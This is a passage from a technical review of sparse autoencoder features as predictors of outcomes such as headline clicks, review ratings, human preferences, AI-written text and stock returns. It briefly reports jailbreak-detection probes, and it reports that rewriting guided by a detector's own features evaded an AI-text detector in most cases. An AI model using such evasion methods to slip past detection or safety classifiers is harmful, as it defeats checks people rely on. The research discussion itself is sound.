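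The choice of examples also affects how narrow a description is. The texts that activate a feature most strongly tend to share something more specific than the rest do, so a feature for European leaders can be described as "articles about Napoleon". Movva and colleagues therefore sampled from the top tenth of active texts, or from the top fifth or half in smaller datasets. They call this a judgement about how specific the hypotheses should be. Showing GPT-4o 10 examples instead of 20 lowered F1 by 0.03, and showing it a ranked list with the numerical activations lowered F1 by 0.06.

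For features in a language model's layers, a finer check is to have a language model predict, from the description alone, which tokens in a text activate the feature (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*). A good score supports the description but doesn't show whether the concept predicts anything.

Checking feature descriptions is more important when the dictionary was trained on other text, because the descriptions were written for different material. Jiang and colleagues used such a dictionary to study how the chat model Grok-4's answers differ from those of nine other models. They wrote new descriptions for the 200 features whose frequency differed most and had a language model summarise them as at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every answer for each hypothesised property. It found that Grok-4's answers clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points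 more often than the others' and invited further interaction 46 points more often. As with HypotheSAEs, these numbers measure the stated property and could be reproduced without the SAE.

### Known topics, headlines, reviews and speeches

Movva and colleagues first tested HypotheSAEs on a problem with known answers. They took about 12,000 Wikipedia articles and set the outcome to 1 for any article in one of the five most common topics, so a good method should return those five topics. HypotheSAEs identified episodes of *The Simpsons* with an F1 of 0.92 against the true labels, and it also found tropical storms. It narrowed roads in the northeastern United States to New York State routes and broadened battles since 1800 to battles of any period.

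They ran two more tests of this kind, one with 15 Wikipedia topics and one with the subjects of bills in Congress. Average F1 across the three was between 0.47 and 0.67. HypotheSAEs scored highest in eight of nine comparisons with other methods. BERTopic, which clusters embeddings into topics, did better in the ninth, a rating of how closely the wording matched the true topics of the bills.

The three real datasets have no known correct hypotheses to compare against, so Movva and colleagues counted how many of 20 hypotheses were significant in a joint regression on held-out texts, after a Bonferroni correction. Besides BERTopic, they compared their method with NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the outcome and then describes its neurons in natural language, and HypoGeniC, which shows a language model labelled examples and prompts it to propose hypotheses. The table gives the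 number of significant hypotheses, with the accuracy of all 20 together in brackets.

| Method | Headlines (AUC) | Yelp (R²) | Congress (AUC) | Significant, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

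The lead in significant hypotheses is much larger than the lead in accuracy. This is partly by design, since the aim is a varied list and a joint regression penalises repetition. But the penalty is small with 10,000 held-out reviews. The 15 significant Yelp hypotheses include "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff", "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff" and at least two more on the same theme, and it would be hard to count these as four separate discoveries.

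Separation and accuracy can also rank hypotheses differently. Among the headlines, references to photographs and images had the largest separation, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51. Surprise had a smaller separation, 0.16, but a higher AUC, 0.56. Separation measures how much a concept matters where it is present, but a rare concept can do little for the AUC because it is absent from most texts.

Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive power was lost at each step. For headlines, the largest drop (0.08 in AUC) came at the first step, when SAE features replaced the embeddings. For Yelp, the largest drop (0.06 in R²) came at the last step, when marks replaced feature values. For Congress, the only loss came from keeping just 20 of the 4,096 features, which suggests that the speeches contained more hypotheses to find.

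They therefore generated 100 hypotheses for the speeches, all from the 2005–07 Congress, and 33 were significant. An earlier study had published 300 two- and three-word phrases that distinguish the parties. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 hypotheses raised this to 0.74. When the regression included the phrase counts, 28 of the 33 hypotheses remained significant.

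This is good evidence that the hypotheses add information beyond that list of phrases. It is weaker evidence that they add information beyond vocabulary in general, since 300 phrases leave out most of the information in a speaker's vocabulary. The hypotheses are clearer than the phrases, though. The phrase "oil companies" is associated with Democratic speakers, but it doesn't show whether those speakers were for or against the companies. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies or their practices.

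On the speeches, the method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70. The method is faster and cheaper because a language model has to read texts only for the 20 selected features. Skipping the comparison of candidate descriptions reduced the cost to $0.15, and 14 hypotheses were significant instead of 15.

### What randomly shown headlines can establish

The headline data come from experiments by Upworthy, a website that randomly showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same article. If one headline did better than another, the cause was therefore its wording or chance, not differences in readers, time of day or subject.

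Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than surprise alone. Suppose one visitor sees "She opened the box and gasped" and another sees "A woman receives a package from her brother after ten years". The first headline mentions surprise, but it is also shorter and doesn't say who sent the box. If it gets more clicks, the experiment shows that these differences together had an effect, but not how much each one contributed. If writers who mention surprise also tend to withhold the ending, the two will occur together across thousands of experiments, and the coefficient on surprise will include the effect of withholding the ending.

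The joint regression separates surprise from the other 19 hypotheses, including those about videos, questions and politics, but it can't adjust for traits that aren't on the list. To isolate surprise, an experimenter would have to write pairs of texts that differ in surprise and as little else as possible, then show them at random.

Movva and colleagues kept only the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each experiment, and the outcome is which of the two had the higher rate. A separation of 0.16 is therefore a difference in the probability of having the higher click rate in such a pair. It does not estimate how many extra clicks a mention of surprise would bring to an ordinary headline.

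### Errors by the annotating model

The last step relies on GPT-4o-mini to apply the descriptions correctly. Errors unrelated to the outcome make a real association look smaller, and the reduction can be severe for rare concepts. Suppose 60 of 1,000 texts contain a concept, and the model marks 90% of them but also 5% of the other 940. It then marks 54 texts correctly and 47 wrongly, and a true separation of 0.24 would shrink to about 0.13.

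Mistakes that depend on the outcome are more dangerous, because they can create an association. GPT-4o-mini reads the whole review, and an angry tone might make it more likely to mark "rude staff" when the reviewer mentions only slow service. Since angry reviews have low ratings, the hypothesis would look stronger than it is. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because the model would make the same mistake there. A researcher could check for this by having people mark a sample of reviews and comparing the model's error rates on high-rated and low-rated ones.

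Agreement between two models is a weaker check, because both can make the same mistake and because they can often agree by chance. Xu, Liu and Ai, whose work on covariates is discussed below, replaced GPT-4o-mini with a free model, Qwen3-30B, after finding that the two agreed on 95.3% of 600 judgements. If each model had marked a random 6% of the texts, they would still have agreed about 89% of the time.

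In HypotheSAEs, the same GPT-4o-mini model chooses among the candidate descriptions and later applies the chosen one. The chosen description therefore works well when GPT-4o-mini applies it, but a person or another model might apply it differently.

### Hypotheses that restate the outcome

HypoGeniC has the highest R² on Yelp. One of its best predictors, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explains 67% of the variance in ratings on its own. But it reveals nothing about restaurants, because disappointed diners give low ratings almost by definition. The same person writes the review and gives the rating at the same time, so both record the same opinion.

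Movva and colleagues make this criticism of HypoGeniC and describe their own hypotheses as more specific. Many are, such as those about dishonest business practices and food safety problems. But others are general, such as "uses exclamation marks enthusiastically to convey positive sentiment" and complaints that the food or experience was mediocre. In the speeches, "criticizes Republican leadership or policies" predicts that the speaker is a Democrat, as most people would expect.

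Statistical tests won't remove such hypotheses, because they do predict the outcome, and ranking by accuracy puts them at the top. Reviews that mention food poisoning have ratings 2.3 stars lower on average, but these mentions are so rare that they explain only 2% of the variance. A restaurant owner would still learn more from the food poisoning hypothesis than from the one about disappointment. One possible remedy is to add a measure of overall sentiment to the regression and see which complaints still predict lower ratings among equally negative reviews.

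### Conditioning on covariates

Other hypotheses are specific but reflect something the researcher wasn't asking about. One of the strongest Republican markers in the speeches is the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which senators use to move routine business along. Republicans held the Senate majority in those years, and the majority handles most of that business, so the association is real but reveals little about political disagreement.

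*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) changes the selection step of HypotheSAEs. The researcher names a covariate, such as whether a speech discusses policy or procedure, and the method selects features that predict the outcome within each group. Since the SAE's features are already fixed, only the regression has to change.

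Their motivating example is that talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have more public land than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 speeches come from states with many parks, where 70% of speeches are by Republicans and 10% mention parks. Another 1,000 come from other states, where 40% are by Republicans and 1% mention parks. Suppose also that party is unrelated to mentioning parks within each group. In the combined data, 67% of the speeches that mention parks are still by Republicans, compared with 54% of the rest.

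Demeaning removes this difference. From each feature value and each outcome, the researcher subtracts the average for that text's group,

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ − (mean of z in i's group),  ỹᵢ = yᵢ − (mean of y in i's group),

and runs the lasso on the results. Only differences within groups remain. Xu and colleagues also weight each text by the inverse of its group's size. Otherwise a pattern that exists only in a small group could have too little influence for the lasso to select it, a problem they call stratum imbalance.

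Subtracting group means fails if a feature predicts opposite outcomes in different groups. In the invented example below, the feature is "criticises the president", and each cell gives the number of speeches by Republicans.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican president | 40 of 200 (20%) | 460 of 800 (57.5%) | −37.5 points |
| Democratic president | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | +37.5 points |
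| Both periods | 200 of 400 (50%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) | 0 |

The feature is highly informative in each period and useless in the combined data. Demeaning doesn't help, because the averages are the same in both periods. The solution is to add an interaction, a column that multiplies the feature by the covariate. With C equal to 1 under a Republican president, a linear regression on the table gives

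y = 0.425 + 0.375z + 0.15C − 0.75zC.

The last term lets the feature's effect change from +0.375 to −0.375. Xu and colleagues run the lasso on features, covariates and interactions together, and rank each feature by its largest coefficient, whether alone or in an interaction. The disadvantage is that every covariate adds another column for each feature, and most of these columns are nearly all zeros when the covariate is rare.

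Xu and colleagues tested both versions on summaries of bills with planted differences. In the imbalance test, two collections covered different subtopics within three areas of social policy. For example, one might have bills on mental health where the other had bills on the drug industry. At the most extreme setting, one collection had 240 social-policy bills and the other had 960, so the overall difference in subject matter could hide the differences in subtopics. GPT-4.1 scored how closely each hypothesis matched the planted one, from 0 to 1. The ordinary lasso averaged 0.39, interactions did no better, and demeaning with reweighting averaged 0.73. A language model that saw examples of exactly the right contrast scored 0.72, so there was little room to improve.

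In the sign-reversal test, by contrast, interactions did better, raising the score from 0.48 to 0.60, while demeaning with reweighting scored 0.45. No single choice works for both problems, so a researcher needs to look at the differences within each group before choosing. Giving a language model the texts with their covariates and asking for hypotheses did worse than the ordinary lasso in both tests.

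There is less evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues used the speeches and a set of mathematics lessons. For the lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' errors, and the covariate was how well they managed behaviour. The ordinary lasso produced hypotheses about handing out materials and enforcing routines. Conditioning replaced these with hypotheses about following up with individual students and having students explain concepts to each other. Two experts per dataset rated the helpfulness of the hypotheses that only one method had found. Those from the conditioned method averaged 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary lasso.

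Each average covers only five hypotheses, and a helpful hypothesis isn't necessarily true. One of the five concerned class discussions of units of weight, which were only 0.6 percentage points more common in lessons with poor handling of errors. Xu and colleagues also point out that their method can't identify which covariates matter, correct for any the researcher left out, or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim.

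### Human preference data

Developers of chat models collect large sets of human choices between two answers to the same prompt, then train models to produce the kind of answer people chose. These choices are an external outcome, and developers have good reason to study what predicts them. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that in six such datasets, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable signal.

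In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to seven datasets. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the differences. Features can be positive or negative, so the sign of a single feature can indicate which answer has more emojis. They keep each dictionary to 32 features, about four of which are active per pair, because larger dictionaries mostly added near-duplicates.

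For each feature z, a logistic regression predicts the choice while controlling for ℓ, the difference in length:

Pr(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where σ is the logistic function. Unlike the final regression in HypotheSAEs, this one uses the feature's values, so β measures the feature's association with the choice. The description has to earn its place separately. A language model marks which of two answers fits the description better (+1, −1, or 0 for neither), and fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values on 300 pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues drop any feature whose correlation isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction.

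This filter is lenient. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, at which point the marks account for only 3% of the feature's variance. Average fidelity was 0.33. About 20 of 32 features passed in a typical dataset, compared with five when the researchers replaced the SAE with principal components, a standard way of summarising embeddings. So the SAE makes features much easier to describe, but the descriptions in this study are only rough guides to the features. Movva, Milli and colleagues call them a starting point and recommend looking at examples.

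Two other checks give more reason for confidence. In the Community Alignment dataset, some of the people who chose the answers also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features active on the pair, compared with 33% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. The features also predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67 across five of the seven datasets, compared with 0.77 for a language model fine-tuned for the task.

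Developers would want to know about some of these preferences before training. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chat models, refusals are 31 percentage points less likely to win, though many of the refused requests were toxic and the refusals appropriate. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, complying with violent or illegal requests lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. Mixing the two datasets could produce something like the bottom row of the table above, where opposite patterns cancel.

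Each dataset has its own dictionary, so the researchers couldn't compare features across datasets directly. Instead, they had a language model apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Like the last step of HypotheSAEs, this comparison tests the stated concepts rather than the features themselves. Answers with flippant jokes were more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

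In the Community Alignment data, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability are 34 points less likely to win, even after controlling for length. People seem to have rejected these answers because they were off the point. For example, when a user asks for help building a first website, one answer starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. Indifference to the environment probably doesn't explain the result, since three-quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The confound is relevance to the prompt, which the features can't capture well because they come from the answers alone.

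A model trained on these choices could still learn to avoid sustainability even where it is relevant. Movva, Milli and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature that did not cause people's choices. To show the effect in practice, they reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would, then picked the safe answer 46% of the time on a standard test, up from 9% (guessing would give 25%). Its other abilities were unaffected. The feature was therefore useful for finding examples that matter for training, whatever the users' reasons for their votes.

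Other studies of preferences take their features from inside a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has GPT-4o describe features from the passages that activate them, then sorts the features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. One positively correlated feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the features of Google's Gemma 2 that best separate preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It takes its feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. Four of the top ten features concern whether statements are correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

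The evidence supports the claim that Gemma's activations contain information that separates true answers from false ones, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that Gemma has developed internal mechanisms for judging answers. A feature described as "untrue remarks" might instead respond to words of denial, which could be more common in answers that correct a misconception. Labeling new answers separately for untrue remarks and for denial would help decide between the two descriptions, but it would not show whether Gemma uses the feature when it writes an answer.

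## Benchmark comparisons with other predictors

An SAE feature can predict an outcome well and still be a poor choice of predictor, because the dense representation it was computed from might do better and a simple count of words might do just as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE features with other predictors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline made the front page.

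### The quiver test

For most of the study, Kantamneni and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2-9B and recorded its activations at the last token of each text. As baselines, they fitted five kinds of classifier, known as probes, to these dense activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which uses the labels of the most similar training texts), boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they ranked features by how much their average values differed between positive and negative training texts, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.

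The aim was to find out whether someone who already had the five baselines would gain anything from SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues call their test the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. On each task, they fit every method, pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data (rows set aside for choosing between methods), and record its AUC on separate test data. They do this with and without the SAE probes, so that

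gain = test AUC of the winner with SAE probes included − test AUC of the winner among the baselines.

Adding an SAE probe to the candidate methods gains nothing if a baseline still has the best validation score, and it can make the test result worse. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. Including the SAE probe means it is selected instead of logistic regression, which lowers the test AUC by 0.02. With about 200 validation texts, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a small lead is often due to chance.

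With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts, SAE probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks and replaced the baselines there, but the average test AUC fell slightly. The other 99 tasks contributed no change, so the SAE probes must have done worse, on average, than the baselines they replaced. The sign of the average change is more informative than its size, because even a gain of 0.02 on each of the 14 tasks would have raised the average by only about 0.002.

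The test may slightly disadvantage SAEs because it included several SAE probes, and each one was another chance for a lucky validation score. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression in a direct comparison. The researchers also used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of features to keep, which if anything helped the SAE probes.

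A more important limitation is that the quiver test always picks a single method, so it doesn't show whether a regression on activations and features together would outperform one on activations alone, which is what a claim of incremental prediction requires. Since all five baselines use the model's activations, the results also don't show how many of the tasks could have been solved using word counts.

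### Scarce data, rare classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs

Kantamneni and colleagues thought SAE probes were more likely to help when data was scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled than when it was plentiful and clean, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features might need fewer examples and fit less noise. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from zero to 50%. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, and they brought none in the same three tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With very few examples, SAE probes often won on the validation data, but mainly because many methods had perfect scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE.

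The fourth condition was a shift in the inputs. In eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Validation data from before the shift is a poor guide to performance after it, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe often performed worse. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it isn't active on the French phrase at all. A reader could not tell this from the feature's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments".

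Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task, detecting when a user asks a chat model for something harmful. They trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). A dense linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. Probes on a handful of SAE features were nearly perfect on the familiar requests but did worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the gap comes from information the SAE discards, since probes on its reconstructions also did slightly worse than probes on the original activations.

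Discussing these results, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might fail such a test. The test depends on the assumption that a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few concepts, which could be false. Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones the classifier can use.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the shifted tasks, using a language model, OpenAI's o1, in place of a person. It ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers dropped the lower-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on two of the tasks, by 0.02 and 0.05, but the shift had lowered it by much more.

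### Finding faults in a dataset

A practical advantage of SAE probes is that a researcher can see what they rely on. In one of the 113 tasks, distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, a single feature that is active mainly on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to find a flaw in the dataset, where the AI texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The DeepMind team found a similar flaw when a question-mark feature separated their two classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such cues before comparing the probes, so the dense probe also benefited from the SAE analysis.

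Simple baselines can expose the same flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression for the ChatGPT task over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores, which were mostly punctuation. They also examined a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar. Both an SAE feature and logistic regression flagged sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which the dataset labels as grammatical. (A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the single feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, so the SAE kept some advantage.)

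In both cases, the researchers used the baseline after they had found the flaw with the SAE. A list of punctuation marks is much easier to interpret for someone who already suspects the punctuation. A stricter test would give one team the SAE and another only the dense probe, and compare what each found in the same amount of time.

### Why Gallifant and colleagues found the opposite

Gallifant and colleagues (EMNLP, November 2025) used three versions of Gemma 2 to detect toxic comments, harmful prompts and jailbreaks. They report that SAE features outperformed both dense activations and TF-IDF scores, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in many texts. On toxic comments in several languages, they report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for SAE features and 0.80 to 0.85 for dense activations, depending on the amount of training data.

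Gallifant and colleagues' comparison was uneven because they summed the SAE features over every token but took the dense activations from the last token alone. If a comment opens with an insult and ends with a full stop, the summed features include the insult, but the dense activations reflect it only if the model carried information about it forward to the full stop. The SAE features' advantage could therefore come entirely from pooling.

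Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of it does. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then added a dense probe with its own form of pooling, in which a text's score is

score = Σₜ aₜ(v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ).

Here xₜ is the dense activation at token t, v is a learned vector that scores each token, and q is another that sets each token's weight. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7% when the comparison included this baseline and allowed a choice between pooled and last-token versions on both sides.

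A comparison can also be unfair when SAE features and neurons are pooled the same way. In 2024, Trenton Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic took the maximum over tokens for both, and reported that features did slightly better on a dataset about biological weapons. But a neuron's maximum, unlike a feature's, may have no particular meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that dense probes performed poorly with this pooling.

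The choice of tasks probably matters too. A single phrase anywhere in a comment can make it toxic, so pooling should help more with toxicity than with many of the 113 tasks, some of which have prompts only a few tokens long. But the DeepMind team found little benefit from pooling on harmful requests. They suggest that the chat model had already gathered the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn.

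Differences in how the studies selected features are harder to assess. Gallifant and colleagues used the whole dictionary, with thresholded values, while Kantamneni and colleagues kept at most 128 features. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold to max-pooled features, performance got worse. Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the 10 to 50 features chosen by their mean difference between classes. Across languages and layers, this gave a higher average F1 than the whole dictionary, although the whole dictionary had the best individual scores. Neither paper reports results for an attention-pooled dense probe on Gallifant and colleagues' datasets, which would be the most useful comparison.

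### Known and unknown concepts

At the ICML conference in 2026, Peng and colleagues argued that the negative results apply only to detecting concepts the researcher already has in mind. The 113 tasks are of this kind, with concepts such as being a basketball player. So is a benchmark by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, on which SAE features lost to four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present. When generating hypotheses, the researcher starts with an outcome and wants to know which concepts predict it. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are well suited to this because they supply a long list of candidate concepts that nobody had to think of in advance. Even familiar concepts can be useful, since a researcher may not have guessed, for example, that surprise predicts clicks.

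This distinction is about the researcher's purpose, and the data can look the same either way. Clicks and front-page placement are both headline labels, and a regression predicts either one the same way. The negative results are therefore relevant to the claim that SAE features predict clicks better than dense activations do. They are much less relevant to whether the features suggest good hypotheses, because a dense probe produces one score per headline, from which an editor can't learn much. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves point out that a dense probe finds a single direction, whereas an SAE can separate several properties that each contribute to the prediction.

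Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery, because once a concept is named, annotators can test it without using the feature. For example, the "living room" feature could suggest a hypothesis from English texts that annotators then test on French texts too. But annotation only protects against false hypotheses. If a concept that affects clicks has no feature, or has one too unreliable for the lasso to select, annotators never test it. The headline study may have missed concepts this way, since its SAE features predicted clicks less well than the embeddings did.

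A fair baseline for discovery must also produce hypotheses. Peng and colleagues mention prompting a language model, topic models, short phrases, and selecting and describing the coordinates of the embedding itself. The last is the most direct test of the SAE because the rest of the procedure stays the same. Each method should get the same texts, annotating model and number of hypotheses, and should be scored by how many of its hypotheses are confirmed on held-out data, counting near-duplicates once.

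HypotheSAEs produced the largest number of significant hypotheses in a comparison of roughly this kind. This is the best evidence for Peng and colleagues' position, although largely the same researchers developed the method and ran the comparison. But Marks reports that a simpler tool, searching the text by meaning, proved to be a good baseline in an auditing exercise where SAEs had initially looked best.

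### Detectors of AI-written text

Whether a person or a language model wrote a text is an external outcome with plenty of labelled data. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, compares several detectors trained on 610,000 texts from COLING, a public collection, including a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression on stylistic counts such as punctuation and parts of speech, and a logistic regression on SAE features from four layers of the original Gemma-2-2B. The figures in the table are AUCs, and the last row is for the SAE regression restricted to features with accurate descriptions, meaning that the activation levels a language model predicts from the description have a rank correlation above 0.7 with the real ones.

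| Detector | COLING texts like those in training | COLING test set | RAID, a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic counts | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| SAE features | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| SAE features with accurate descriptions | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |

SAE features did best on unfamiliar texts, which seems to contradict the earlier results on shifted inputs. Their advantage seems to come from leaving the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adapted the other detector's weights to the COLING texts. SAE features taken from the fine-tuned model had an AUC of only 0.831 on the COLING test set, slightly below the fine-tuned model's own score. A linear probe on the original model's dense activations would show whether the SAE contributes anything further, but the paper's baselines don't include one.

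The nearest substitute is *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan et al., August 2026). Quaremba and colleagues fitted linear probes to dense last-token activations from Llama-3-8B, after reducing each layer to 100 principal components. On unfamiliar texts, these probes improved on existing detectors by up to 11 points of AUC, and they came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training examples. The study also used RAID, but with different samples and a different model, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, dense linear probes can also generalise well on this task, which makes it hard to credit the SAE with the strong performance in the table.

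The SAE does make the detector easier to inspect. On a collection of academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, even the one based on stylistic counts, which suggests that the dataset made the task too easy. The SAE features suggest that formatting was the reason. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and in 11 by people. In the more varied COLING texts, the strongest features from the original Gemma included HTML attributes and the standard wording of software licences, which indicate where a text came from more than who wrote it. A high score on unfamiliar texts doesn't rule out reliance on such cues, because the new texts may contain them too.

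The researchers also tested whether the described properties affect the detector's classification. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove one property at a time, then compared the change in the detector's score with the importance the detector had assigned to the corresponding feature. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews, but only 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING. The list of features can also help people avoid detection. A plain request to make an AI text sound more human changed the classification at most 8.7% of the time, while three rounds of rewriting guided by the active features changed it 60% to 100% of the time.

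### Baselines for a study of an external outcome

A study that uses SAE features to predict an outcome should compare them with the dense representation, word counts, text length, a topic model and direct prompting. It should score each baseline alone and with the features added, because features that predict less accurately than a baseline can still improve its accuracy when combined with it. For example, word counts might reach an AUC of 0.70 and the features 0.66, while a regression on both reaches 0.73.

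The dense representation should come from the same layer and the same texts, with as much tuning as the features received and a choice between last-token and attention pooling. It also helps to fit a probe to the SAE's reconstruction, x̂. If that probe does worse than one on x, the SAE has lost predictive information. If it does as well but the features do worse, the problem lies elsewhere, because any linear probe on x̂ is also a linear regression on the features:

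w · x̂ = w · (Vz + b) = (Vᵀw) · z + w · b.

The features therefore contain all the information that the probe on the reconstruction uses, so the gap probably comes from feature selection, the penalty or overfitting.

A penalised regression on TF-IDF scores for single words and short phrases is usually a sufficient word-count baseline. If it predicts the outcome as well as the SAE features do, the study provides no evidence that the prediction required a language model's representation, though the SAE features may still be easier to interpret.

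A baseline for text length needs only a regression on the number of tokens. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one feature identified three different news categories with AUCs of about 0.99. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, but the researchers concluded that it was tracking text length. Comparing the feature with a length baseline would reveal this immediately, whereas the description would mislead a researcher.

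A topic model controls for a common confound, the text's subject, which many SAE features respond to. The researcher should fit the topic model on the training texts, put the topics into the regression first and then add the features. If the features no longer improve the predictions, they probably predicted the outcome only because they tracked the subject.

A prompted language model can serve as a baseline for either prediction or discovery. For prediction, the researcher gives the model each held-out text and asks it to estimate the outcome. For discovery, the researcher asks the model for hypotheses, as in HypoGeniC, and scores them the same way as the SAE's. If the study concerns a concept the researcher could already name, the model can mark which texts contain it. Outcomes that were public before the model's training ended can leak into the prediction test, because the model may have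 memorized them, so the held-out outcomes should be more recent than its training data.

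## Forecasting studies: stock returns and earnings

A stock forecast is useful only if it relies on information available before the trade. Researchers can meet this condition for the regression by fitting it to earlier years and testing it on later ones. The condition is harder to meet for the language model, because its training data may include text about the test years.

### Trading on news alerts

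Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, predicted stock returns from 2.1 million Reuters alerts (headlines with short summaries) about US-listed firms, published from 2015 to 2024. They kept only alerts published between 4 pm and 9 am, before the market opened, so that the news came before the returns it was used to predict. They ran each alert through Google's Gemma-2-9B and used an SAE on layer 20 to extract 131,072 features.

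Most of those features have nothing to do with finance. To find the ones that do, the researchers listed 46 topics, such as leverage, inflation and hedging, and had GPT write short phrases about each. They kept 7,278 features that were strongly active on one topic's phrases and much less active on those of most other topics. This step used neither the alerts nor any stock returns, so it couldn't leak the outcome.

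At the start of each year, they fitted a logistic regression to the preceding four years, predicting whether a stock rose over the three days around an alert. Since the alerts begin in 2015, the first possible test year is 2019. In the test years, they averaged the predictions for all of a firm's alerts on the same day. They then bought the fifth of firms with the highest predictions and sold short the fifth with the lowest (a bet that the price will fall), holding both from market open to close.

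They scored the resulting portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. For daily returns on a long-short portfolio like this one, the annualised version is

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (mean daily return) / (standard deviation of daily returns),

where 252 is the approximate number of trading days in a year. A portfolio that gains 0.1% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, has a Sharpe ratio of about 3.2. The table compares the features with a dense benchmark, the final-layer activations of the same model.

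| Predictors | Sharpe ratio, firms weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, firms weighted by size | Daily accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense benchmark | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| 500 features | 4.50 | 1.90 | 51.38% |
| 3,000 features | 4.95 | 1.92 | 51.42% |
| All 7,278 features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

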